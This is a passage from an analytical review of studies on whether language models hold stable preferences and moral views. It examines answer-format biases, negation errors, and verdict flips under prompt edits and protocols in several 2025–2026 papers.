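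Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. On three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. They doubt that carelessness explains all the inconsistencies, because people who passed attention checks also gave inconsistent ratings.

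The paper calls the inconsistency "directionally biased" because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. That gap is between different people, so it does not show that rewording moved anyone's ratings in a particular direction. Part of it may arise because someone who rates most requests near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

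Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering such ratings would improve the trained model. If ratings on a question show no consistent pattern, training may leave the model's answer to depend on chance or incidental features of the prompt, which would be a model's nearest equivalent to a non-attitude.

### Does instability show that there is no preference?

A common argument against model preferences has two premises:

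1. A settled preference for A over B would survive irrelevant changes to the prompt.
2. The model's answers do not survive such changes.
3. Therefore the model has no settled preference for A over B.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but "survive" is ambiguous. If it means that every answer must stay the same, response noise makes premise 1 false, because a model that answers A 90% of the time under every wording has a clear lean but will still sometimes answer differently. If it means that the average answer must stay on the same side, premise 1 is much more plausible, but a few changed answers no longer establish premise 2. Röttger and colleagues found contradictions in Mistral 7B's answers, but its overall political position stayed in the same quarter of the chart. These contradictions are evidence against settled views on those propositions, but much weaker evidence against a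 general political lean.

An average can also suggest a preference that doesn't exist. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A in 75% of contexts can express a weak preference. But a model that always picks the first option will also choose A 75% of the time if A comes first in 75% of the prompts. The average supports a preference only if the tester has balanced features such as option order.

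Another objection to premise 1 is that a model might have a preference that some prompts mask, or block. The objection is strong if removing an instruction restores the preference, but weak if the obstacle is a permanent tendency of the model. A model that always picks the first option in multiple choice has no disposition to choose A in that format, even if it consistently recommends A in free text. One could say that the model has both dispositions and that only the free-text one is its real preference. This reply faces what Handfield and Bird call the privileging problem, because it needs a principle to explain why one of several conflicting dispositions counts as the real one, and the difference between multiple choice and free text doesn't provide one by itself.

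Premise 2 fails if the prompt changes are relevant to the choice. A model with a steady preference for the safer of two drugs should switch from A to B when the prompt adds that A has dangerous side effects. Its preference between A and B changes because it still prefers the safer drug. The argument is most convincing for changes that give no reason to switch, such as swapping the option labels, and even then only if they change answers more than rerunning the same prompt does.

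### Does a consistent shift show a stable disposition?

The opposite argument starts from order in the changes:

1. A perturbation moves the model's answers the same way across many wordings and questions.
2. A consistent response to one kind of stimulus manifests a stable disposition.
3. Therefore the model has a stable disposition.

This argument is sound if the tester has ruled out chance and scoring errors, but it does not identify which disposition the model has. Suppose a model answers A when the user favours A and B when the user favours B. It has a stable disposition to agree with the user, but its answers are no evidence that it prefers either A or B.

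Deference and a preference can also coexist. In the model of pushes and leanings described earlier, set decisiveness to 1 and susceptibility to 2:

| Stance toward A | Chance of A if the user favours B | With no cue | If the user favours A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 73% | 95% | 99% |

A user who favours B lowers the chance of A in every row. With a stance of 0, the model has no preference to override. With a stance of 1, the model usually answers A unless the user favours B, and with a stance of 3 it usually answers A either way. The size of the drop is a poor measure of how strong the preference was, because the largest drop, 46 points, occurs at a stance of 1 rather than 0.

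A model's lean toward an answer may count as stable even if it gives way under pressure, depending on which disposition is being claimed. The lean may predict answers to neutral questions well and answers to opinionated users badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis handles masked dispositions by making the stimulus more specific. On this approach, a model with a stance of 1 is disposed to answer A when nobody offers an opinion, but not when the user favours B.

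A consistent shift can also come from the answer format. Röttger and colleagues saw answers move toward disagreement in free writing. That shift could reflect a disposition to agree when a prompt forces a choice, rather than any political value.

### Rival views of what lies behind the answers

Researchers disagree about which stable dispositions, if any, explain a model's answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, argue that each model has a system of values. They measured ten values, such as power and tradition, by putting 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, and compared the results with survey data from about 95,000 people. They report that a model's answers "swing" from run to run around a centre that resists correction. Many of the models' answers also varied less than those of any national population. That is weak evidence for settled values, because a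 country's spread includes differences between people, while each model is a single system. For further evidence of a fixed centre, Zhang and colleagues cite a task in which models predicted the emoji for a tweet and often repeated the same wrong answer. This shows a consistent bias, which need not be a value.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) argue that coherent values emerge in larger models. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) report tests that cast doubt on that coherence. They also contrast the claim with a view they attribute to Shanahan and colleagues (2023). On that view, a model can produce a vast number of characters and has no single stable identity, and the prompt helps to select which character answers.

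Values may instead depend on the kind of task, as the student's preferences between bets did. Trhlik and colleagues designed their writing tasks to test this. Freedman and Toni defend a similarly limited claim, that models have priorities within particular decision settings.

The most sceptical position is that models have no settled values. Ajayi and colleagues mention the idea of a text generator with "no evaluative core" alongside the character view, but the two lead to different predictions. On the character view, each character could have steady values even if the model as a whole had none.

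The table gives each view's predictions when the prompt contains no hint of what the user wants, or when opposing hints cancel out. Otherwise, deference to the user could produce the same shift under any of the four views.

| View | Average answer | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| One system of values | Stays on the same side across wordings, tasks and roles, unless the question is close | Low across wordings and runs on clear questions, higher on close ones |
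| Characters selected by the prompt | Shifts on many questions together when the prompt suggests another character | Low once the character is clear, higher between runs if the prompt leaves it open |
| Values conditional on context | Steady across paraphrases within a task, but shifts between tasks | Low within a task, high when results from several tasks are combined |
| No settled value | No lasting lean once effects of answer format are removed | High between runs, or between wordings if each happens to fix an answer |

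The character and context views are the hardest to tell apart, because a change of task may also suggest a different character. A model writing a tabloid article, for instance, may answer as a tabloid journalist would. One way to separate the two views is to hold the task fixed and vary only the signs of who is writing. If answers to many unrelated questions then shift together toward those the suggested character would give, the character view explains the result better.

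## Changes of answer that are not changes of judgment

If a model answers "no" when asked whether it approves of breaking a promise, the answer may reflect a judgment about breaking the promise. It may also reflect a tendency to answer "no" or to choose the last option, since most such prompts end with "yes or no". Response-form bias is a tendency to favor a word, letter or position in the answer format, regardless of what the answer means. It can shift answers the same way across many questions, so it can look like a stable moral leaning.

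### A lean toward "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The first of its four studies used 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group, with 285 people from a representative US sample (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The second study reworded the dilemmas, and the third used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum.

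The researchers had to separate two biases. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing over acting, which many people share. A yes-no bias favours one answer word whatever it implies. An example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* shows the difference. A roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call:

| Respondent | "Do you leave the call to help?" | "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" |
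|---|---|---|
| Favours helping | Yes | No |
| Favours doing nothing | No | Yes |
| Leans toward "no" | No | No |

The models showed both biases. 404 Media reports that reversing the question on the Reddit conflicts produced a gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models.

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version Meta fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The version without that training did not, and neither did one other researchers fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. For this model, at least, chatbot training seems to have introduced the lean toward "no".

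Reversing the question shows that something other than the verdict affects the answer, but it doesn't identify the cause. The cause could be the word "no", its place at the end of the prompt, or a general tendency to avoid affirming anything. Labels can also change answers when the question isn't yes/no. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments did not hold.

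### Separating the word, its position and the stance

Huang reverses each feature of the question separately. One change replaces "approve" with "oppose", and another replaces "yes or no" with "no or yes". Together they give four versions of each question. The table shows invented results for one dilemma, with each share of "yes" answers also rescaled so that −1 means always "no" and +1 means always "yes":

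| Question | Ends "yes or no" | Ends "no or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | 50% yes (0.0) | 60% yes (+0.2) |
| Do you oppose? | 10% yes (−0.8) | 20% yes (−0.6) |

Three simple calculations recover the components:

- **Word:** the average of all four scores is −0.3, a pull toward "no".
- **Position:** the left column averages −0.4 and the right column −0.2. Half the difference is −0.1, a pull toward the option that comes last.
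- **Stance:** the top row averages +0.1 and the bottom row −0.7. Half the difference is +0.4, a lean toward approval.

Across all four versions, the model sides with the action 70% of the time, if answering "no" to an "oppose" question counts as siding with it. A tester who used only the top-left question would see an even split and conclude that the model had no view. A tester who swapped only the verb would average the left column and get −0.4. Huang calls this the apparent bias, the sum of the word and position pulls.

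These four versions still cannot separate the word "yes" from the act of affirming, because "yes" always affirms. Huang therefore adds a third reversal, in which the prompt tells the model to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the other way round. This makes eight versions. A model that gives the affirmative answer too often under both mappings, both verbs and both orders has what Huang calls verdict attachment. It tends to say that it approves of an action and also that it opposes the same action.

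### What the crossed questions found

Huang put 20 dilemmas, nearly all taken unchanged from Cheung and colleagues' materials, to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. With different reasoning settings, this made 23 configurations and about 1.35 million trials. The main analysis uses 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two veterinary ones. These five configurations, all with reasoning turned off, show the contrast:

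| Model | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Verdict attachment (A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

An apparent bias of −0.91 means Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" about 95% of the time, averaged over "approve" and "oppose". This bias came almost entirely from the word and its position. Its exact size is uncertain because only 43% of the model's planned sets of four answers were complete and readable.

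The bottom three models would pass an ordinary reversed-question test, yet they affirmed too often when letters replaced "yes" and "no". GPT-5.6 Luna's score of +0.42 means that it answered affirmatively about 71% of the time. Huang found similar values for Luna with the labels "1" and "2" and with plus and minus signs, so the letters themselves are not the cause.

Huang interprets verdict attachment as a component that the ordinary question hides. For Luna, this requires a strong pull toward the word "no" that cancels the attachment in the ordinary question. Luna showed little sign of such a pull with other labels. It leaned toward the affirmative phrase with "I do" and "I do not", and had almost no word pull with the Chinese words for yes and no. Some of the attachment may therefore arise only in the relabelled questions.

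Measured verdict attachment also depends on how the tester reverses the question. When Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course of action, instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, and the interval around the new figure included zero. In the yes/no version, the full rewrite showed a pull toward "no" of −0.29, while the verb swap had shown almost none. The +0.42 figure therefore describes Luna's answers to one kind of reversal, not how readily the model affirms in general.

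Reasoning before answering reduced the apparent bias in some models, from −0.91 to −0.22 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.32 to −0.04 in Claude Opus 5. In GPT-5.4 mini, the apparent bias rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort. Luna's apparent bias barely changed, but its verdict attachment halved. A tester who only reversed the question would have missed that improvement.

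### Checking the answers against a scale

To measure stance separately, Huang asked each model to rate both courses of action in a dilemma by how acceptable each was, how right it was, or how much the model should choose it. The 24 versions of the rating question varied the wording, the range of the scale and which end meant "acceptable". The difference between the two courses' average ratings gives a stance from −1 to +1. Ratings also depend on format. In the median configuration, about 90% of the variance between versions came from the versions themselves and only 10% from reruns, which is why Huang averages over so many versions.

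With stance measured separately, the logistic model described earlier can estimate how susceptible each model is to the answer format and how decisively it answers. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, the fitted curve gives these chances of choosing a course of action:

| Stance toward the course | If choosing it requires "yes" | If choosing it requires "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% |
| +0.7 | 68% | 95% |

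Because of saturation, the gap narrows from 50 points on the tied dilemma to 27 on the clearer one. A small average bias is therefore stronger evidence of robustness when more of the dilemmas are close. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was near a tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still had a fitted word pull close to zero. Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three, so its small average bias is much weaker evidence of robustness.

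Huang tested the fit by predicting Haiku's biases on ten new dilemmas before looking at its yes/no answers. The predicted word pull was −0.44 and the observed pull was −0.49. The predicted position pull was −0.37 and the observed pull was −0.32. Predictions for single dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. Reusing the old average would have predicted the position pull better than the fit did. The fit is more useful for explaining why a bias appears on some dilemmas and not others than for forecasting a particular answer.

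### Removing the answer format

The most direct check is to let the model answer freely. Huang told models to state the one course of action they would take, without using yes, no or a letter. Two other models, from different companies, then recorded the choice in each answer. Across 21 configurations and 23,035 answers, both judges found a clear choice in 97.5% of cases. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored. In all 159 disagreements, one judge found a choice and the other did not.

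The judges' agreement shows that the transcription is reliable, but the free-text format could still have influenced the answers they transcribed. Comparing methods is a better test of that influence. In the median configuration, the free-text stance correlated at 0.87 with the rating scale, and equally well with the balanced average of the two-way questions. A model thus tends to rank the dilemmas similarly however it answers, even when its raw "yes" and "no" answers conflict. But correlation ignores uniform shifts, so it could stay at 0.87 even if free text moved every answer ten points toward inaction. Röttger and colleagues saw a shift of that general kind when they switched their models from multiple choice to free writing.

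### Negation and conditionals

Adding "not" to a question changes its content as well as its form. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 23 models on 14 dilemmas in fields such as medicine, finance and war. They presented a proposed decision for each dilemma in four forms, and the model had to agree or disagree. With 30 runs per form, they collected 39,975 valid answers.

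They then converted each answer into a verdict on the underlying action. Agreeing that a desperate parent should rob a store counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing that the parent should not rob it. For each model and dilemma, their index is the highest endorsement rate among the four forms minus the lowest. It averaged 0.52 overall, 0.81 for small open-source models, and 0.36 for both American and Chinese commercial models. Chance alone would give a model with a true endorsement rate of 50% in every form an average index of about 0.19 with 30 runs per form, which is too small to explain these results.

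Elkins and Chun conclude that models, especially the open-source ones, respond to the phrase "rob the store" and miss the "not". Undoing their conversion suggests another explanation. The proposals below come from the robbery dilemma, and the percentages are the shares of "disagree" answers over all 14 dilemmas:

| Proposal | Open-source | US commercial | Chinese commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should rob the store | 71% | 75% | 69% |
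| They should not rob the store | 80% | 40% | 27% |
| They should save their daughter even if they must rob the store | 54% | 66% | 66% |
| They should not save their daughter if they must rob the store | 97% | 61% | 49% |

The open-source models mostly disagreed with every proposal. Applying Huang's arithmetic to the first two rows gives them a pull of −0.52 toward "disagree" and a stance of +0.09 toward the action. For the US models, the pull is −0.15 and the stance is −0.35, so their answers depend more on what the proposal recommends. The last two rows are hard to explain if models miss the "not". Without that word, the last proposal says nearly the same as the one above it, so models that ignored the "not" should have disagreed about 54% of the time instead of 97%.

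Two models behaved similarly in both studies. Claude Haiku 4.5, which leaned strongly toward "no" in Huang's tests, had the highest index of any commercial model in Elkins and Chun's ranking, at 0.71. Gemini 3 Flash had a perfect score of 0.00, which may partly reflect clear-cut answers, since few of Huang's dilemmas were close for Gemini.

Elkins and Chun attribute the commercial models' advantage to greater investment in alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its developers intend. But the open-source models were also all small, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of alignment from that of size. When Cheung and colleagues compared Llama models, they found that chatbot training had made a related bias worse.

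### Is misreading a negation a failure of judgment?

Someone who thinks an action is permissible but optional can consistently disagree with both "they should" and "they should not." Elkins and Chun chose dilemmas for their moral ambiguity, which makes such a view more likely, yet their index would give that pair of answers the maximum inconsistency score of 1. Similarly, a respondent may neither "approve" nor "oppose." Huang's free-text results only partly resolve this problem, because committing to one course doesn't rule out regarding the other as acceptable.

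The possible explanations differ most clearly when the model favours the action:

| Explanation | Model favours the action: "should" / "should not" | Model rejects the action: "should" / "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and judges correctly | Agree / disagree | Disagree / agree |
| Ignores "not" | Agree / agree | Disagree / disagree |
| Strong pull toward "disagree" | Disagree / disagree | Disagree / disagree |

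Open-source models agreed with the plain "should" proposal only 29% of the time, so for most of their answers, also disagreeing with the "should not" version could mean either that the model ignored "not" or that it tends to answer "disagree". Testers could distinguish these explanations by using dilemmas in which the model clearly favours acting, by asking the model to restate the proposal before answering, or by replacing "should not rob the store" with "should leave the store alone". If the model restates the proposal correctly and still disagrees with both versions, misreading is not the explanation. The tester should then ask whether the model considers both choices acceptable.

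A model that overlooks "not" is judging a different proposal from the one in the prompt. Its view of robbery may be steady, so the error is weak evidence that it lacks a settled moral view. But the error is more serious than a preference for the last option on a list, because the model has misunderstood the question. Someone who asks whether they should not withdraw their retirement savings could get the opposite of the advice the model would otherwise give, even if its view of early withdrawals is stable.

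## Moral verdicts that change because the case is close

A model may change its verdict after a small edit because the case was close. A model that blames the narrator of a dispute in 55% of runs is near its decision boundary, the point at which it is equally likely to give either of two answers. An edit of a given strength changes the probability of each answer most at that point. If most flips come from such cases, they are weak evidence about whether the model has settled views on clearer ones.

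If verdicts flipped only because cases were close, the flips would concentrate in cases where rerunning the same prompt also gives different verdicts. They would also go in both directions about equally often, because closeness favours neither side. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of Reddit disputes is large enough to test both predictions.

### Eleven edits to 2,939 disputes

The models chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the story lacks the information to decide. Each dispute had eleven altered versions, three with surface edits, six with persuasion cues and two with a changed point of view. Four models judged them all and, with a few answers missing, gave 129,156 judgments. Of these, 12.4% differed from the verdict on the original text.

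| Model | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Point of view | Published noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

The point-of-view column combines several changes. Retelling a story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, but a first-person rewrite changed 21.3%, even though Reddit posts are normally in the first person already. That rewrite mainly removed the forum's slang, so "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" The new instructions also replaced the forum's verdict labels, such as "YTA" for "You're the Asshole", with neutral ones such as "At_Fault". Much of the 24.3% may therefore come from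 the new labels or the missing forum setting rather than the narrator's perspective.

### Whether surface flips are only noise

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface flips fall largely within the noise floor. Their floor is the share of cases in which three runs of the unchanged prompt did not all agree. That is a stricter test than the one the edited prompts faced, since a flip compares only two verdicts. Suppose a model gives one verdict 95% of the time and another 5% of the time:

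| Comparison, with nothing edited | Chance of a difference |
|---|---|
| Three runs do not all agree | 14% |
| Two single runs differ | 10% |
| A new run differs from the majority of three earlier runs | 6% |

If no case drew three different verdicts, the chance that two runs differ is exactly two-thirds of the published floor. That lowers the floor to about 2.6% for GPT-4.1, 4.1% for Claude, 6.5% for Qwen and 8.9% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's surface flips still look like noise, and Qwen's exceed the floor only slightly. But GPT-4.1's rate of 7.3% is above its published floor and nearly three times the corrected one. Averaging the four models hid this excess because DeepSeek's high floor offset GPT-4.1's low one.

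Some of the extra flips may be reasonable. In a dispute about body image, one surface edit deleted a sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight, which could matter to the verdict.

Reruns are also an incomplete baseline for larger edits. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure is poor evidence that the model is sensitive to gender. The researchers recommend comparing a targeted edit with a neutral paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text. The Reddit study has no such control for point of view. Each of its surface edits added, removed or changed only one sentence or minor detail, while the third-person version rewrote the whole story, so the gap between 7.5% and 24.3% partly reflects how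 much text changed.

### Which changes push verdicts one way

If a model judges the same prompt twice, noise alone should flip its verdict from blame to no blame as often as the reverse, however rare blame is. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's reruns, 15 flips moved toward blaming the narrator and 20 toward clearing them, which is consistent with noise alone.

Their counts for the altered prompts are less balanced. In the table, a narrator counts as blamed if the verdict faults either the narrator or everyone. The last column is the difference divided by the approximate number of judgments, and the surface row is the total minus the other kinds of edit.

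| Change | Flips toward blame | Flips toward clearing | Net shift toward blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | 239 | 490 | −0.7 points |
| Cues against the narrator | 1,931 | 601 | +3.8 points |
| Cues in the narrator's favour | 1,404 | 938 | +1.3 points |
| Point of view | 1,852 | 1,254 | +2.5 points |
| Protocol | 395 | 1,715 | about −9 points |

Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts but moved the average by less than a point. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe these flips as largely symmetric, and they do nearly cancel out. For GPT-4.1, whose surface flips exceed its noise floor, this looks like destabilization, because wording affects individual verdicts but with little overall direction.

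The point-of-view rewrites moved verdicts from blaming one party toward blaming everyone or no one. Claims that other people thought the narrator was wrong had the largest effect of any persuasion cue, moving verdicts 4.3 points toward blame.

Cues meant to help the narrator moved verdicts slightly toward blame overall. A line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspect. But the edit sometimes also removed an expression of remorse. In one story it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up", and a human reader might also judge the narrator more harshly without that sentence.

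One dispute shows how a close case can be mistaken for a push in one direction. A narrator questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine had made her anxious before. Three models first said that no one was at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. After the narrator added that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four blamed him. Across all the edits to this story, 24 of the 26 flips went from clearing the narrator to blaming him. Every model had started by clearing him, so no flip could have gone from blame to clearing, and the imbalance is weak evidence of a push toward blame. With eleven edits and four models, he was blamed in 24 of the 44 judgments, or about half. The models were probably divided about this story from the start, and their first verdicts all happened to clear him.

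### Changing the protocol

The largest changes came from how Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict. In their standard protocol, the model gave its verdict first and then explained it. They also tried asking for the explanation first, or moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation. Verdicts under any two of these structured protocols differed in 22% to 28% of 400 judgments of unedited stories.

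In another test, the models received only the story, with no request for a verdict. A separate model then classified their free-form advice, and its labels differed from the structured verdicts in 51% to 55% of cases. Part of that gap is classification error. In a check of 59 responses, two human raters agreed with each other on 68% and with the automatic labels on 48% and 56%. The share of verdicts against the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, partly because 21% of the free-form responses contained no verdict. Agreement was much better on whether a response blamed the narrator, so the direction of this change is more trustworthy than its size.

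Across all the protocol changes, flips that cleared the narrator outnumbered flips that blamed them by 4.3 to 1. The imbalance remains when free-form advice is excluded, at about 3.2 to 1. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the pattern as a pull toward "no blame" in borderline cases. But every comparison starts from the verdict-first protocol, which produced the most verdicts against the narrator. If the comparisons had started from a more lenient protocol, switching to verdict-first would have looked like a pull toward blame. The ratio therefore shows that the protocols differ in severity, but not which level of severity is the model's own.

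Letting the models reason at length before answering made their verdicts only slightly more consistent across protocols. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured protocols in 67.8% of cases without extended thinking and 69.2% with it. For DeepSeek, the figures were 58.6% for V3 and 61.3% for R1, its reasoning counterpart.

### Whether earlier disagreement predicts a flip

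To test closeness directly, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran unedited stories 15 times. They measured how divided the verdicts were in runs 2 to 15 using normalized entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts agree and 1 when they are spread evenly. They counted flips against run 1, which they held out so that the same verdict could not affect both measures.

In every model, verdicts tended to flip more often in cases where the model's answers were more divided. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, so how divided a case was accounts for 5% to 24% of the variation in how often verdicts flipped. The true correlation is probably stronger, because a dozen or so answers per case give only rough estimates of both quantities. GPT-4.1 also had few divided cases, which left little variation from which to measure a correlation.

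The link between entropy and flips does not by itself show that edits tip close cases. If reruns of a case often disagree, its verdict will also flip often after an edit that has no effect. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's fitted curves, the chance of a flip rises from 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4. If entropy is scaled to five verdicts, 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35 between two of them. Two unedited runs of such a case would differ about 45% of the time, so rerun noise could account for the whole flip rate. At 0.05, the split is about 98 to 2, and two unedited runs would differ only about 3% of the time. On these figures, the flips that only an edit can explain are in the cases that looked clear. The fitted rates are best read as a rough guide, since even the lower ones exceed the study's overall average of 12.4%.

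Studies that read answer probabilities directly avoid the problem, because they involve no random draw. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, edited 4,200 French questions by removing accents and apostrophes or adding typos. The questions came from seven tasks, one of which asks for moral judgments. They sorted each model's correct answers by the gap in probability between its top two options. In all six models, the quarter with the narrowest gaps had the highest share of answers that turned wrong after the edits. This is good evidence that small edits change close answers more often, though it covers only flips from right to wrong and pools the moral questions with the rest.

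The link between a model's uncertainty and the instability of its answers can also be stronger than in the Reddit study. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports on models that answer questions about medical images. When a question whose answer flipped under paraphrase was compared with one whose answer did not, the model's uncertainty on a single pass was higher for the question that flipped about 82% of the time.

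### Verdicts that look fragile

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also report that shared verdicts, "no one at fault" and "everyone at fault", flip far more often than "other party at fault", which they take as a sign that the underlying cases are morally ambiguous. The ranking is plausible, but the rates behind it are unreliable. The paper gives the flip rate for "no one at fault" as 30.2% in one place and 54.0% in another. In its main table, 30.2% appears only as Qwen's rate for changes of point of view. The 54.0% comes from a set of rates that also conflicts with the paper's other results. That set gives 29.8% for verdicts against the narrator alone, but elsewhere the paper reports rates for the same verdicts of about 9% for surface edits and persuasion cues and 42.3% for point of view, which average to about 15% over the eleven edits.

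Rare verdicts would look fragile even if the prompt edits had no effect, because a rerun tends to produce the model's usual verdict. "Other party at fault" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts, and most changes were toward it. In cases where at least one model changed its verdict, agreement between the models rose by 1.8 points, which is consistent with some changes replacing an unusual first answer with a more typical one.

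### Clear cases that move anyway

Some verdicts change in cases that do not look close. In the Reddit study, 37.9% of disputes kept their verdicts through the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Closeness could still be part of the explanation, since a larger change to the prompt can flip less close cases, but the size of the change would then matter as much as how close the case is. Even "other party at fault", the most stable verdict, changed in 40.5% of cases across the four protocols.

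Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, chose cases with an obvious answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. They placed a short, unrelated passage before each case, describing, for example, a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. Unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the moral action by more than 30 percentage points on average. Neutral and pleasant passages also lowered it, which suggests that much of the drop came from adding any text at all. The other three models were less affected, but each still chose the moral action least often after unpleasant passages.

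These results weaken the closeness account less than they first appear to, because a small model may have been unsure about cases that were clear to the people who labelled them. On 250 Reddit disputes, unpleasant passages raised the probability that Gemma-3-4B would blame everyone by about 7 points, while the much larger GPT-4.1 showed no significant change.

A comparison between models is consistent with Shaw and colleagues' results. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, then added context that favoured breaking it, for example by turning anonymous hostages into the reader's family. Most shifts were 5 to 15 points toward breaking the rule. Models that had been more evenly divided did not shift detectably more than models that had firmly kept to the rule. But these figures are averages over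 many dilemmas, and a model that breaks the rule 30% of the time overall could give mixed answers on every dilemma or consistent answers on nearly all of them. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether close cases move more within a model. The added context is also morally relevant, so the shifts are not errors.

### Equally strong beliefs that differ in stability

If only closeness to the boundary determined how easily an answer changes, two answers equally far from it should be equally easy to change. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested this for factual beliefs about city locations, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which would make the Oslo belief easier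 to change.

They trained a classifier, called a probe, to estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it treats a statement as true. For a believed statement *P*, they then paired *P* with every other statement *x* that the model does not reject, and probed the sentence "Given *x*, *P*". The stability of the belief is

γ(*P*) = share of statements *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*

where *t* is the lowest probability of any statement that the probe classes as a belief. A stability of 0.9 means that *P* stays above that threshold alongside 90% of the other statements. The probability of *P* on its own predicted less than half of the variation in stability. The median share over 12 models was 39% to 47%, depending on the subject.

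Dies and colleagues then matched pairs of beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability. They asked each model whether each belief was true and challenged the answer three times, with lines such as "Are you sure about that?" The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points per challenge. The 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one.

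The matching also doesn't rule out that answers moved because they were close calls. Dies and colleagues matched beliefs on the probe's estimate, not on the probability the model gave its answer before the first challenge. Two beliefs could both score 0.9 on the probe while the model answers "true" with 99% probability for one and 80% for the other, and the second answer would be easier to move. Their measure of movement also ignores direction, so it counts a rise in the model's confidence under challenge the same as a fall.

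### How much closeness explains

How close a case is predicts moderately well which verdicts will flip, especially after small edits. It explains much less about which way they flip. Surface edits best match the pattern expected from closeness alone, since they flip many verdicts but barely change the average. The persuasion cues, point-of-view rewrites and protocols all changed the average, so each must also have pushed verdicts in a particular direction.

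A flip on a close case is weak evidence that a model lacks settled moral views, because a model with firm views on most disputes would still be divided on some. A consistent shift needs a different explanation, even if it appears mainly in close cases. For the Reddit verdicts, possible explanations include the model's trust in the narrator, the wording of the labels and the order in which it had to answer. The published flip rates are not enough to tell these apart.

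## What opposite cues reveal about moral choices

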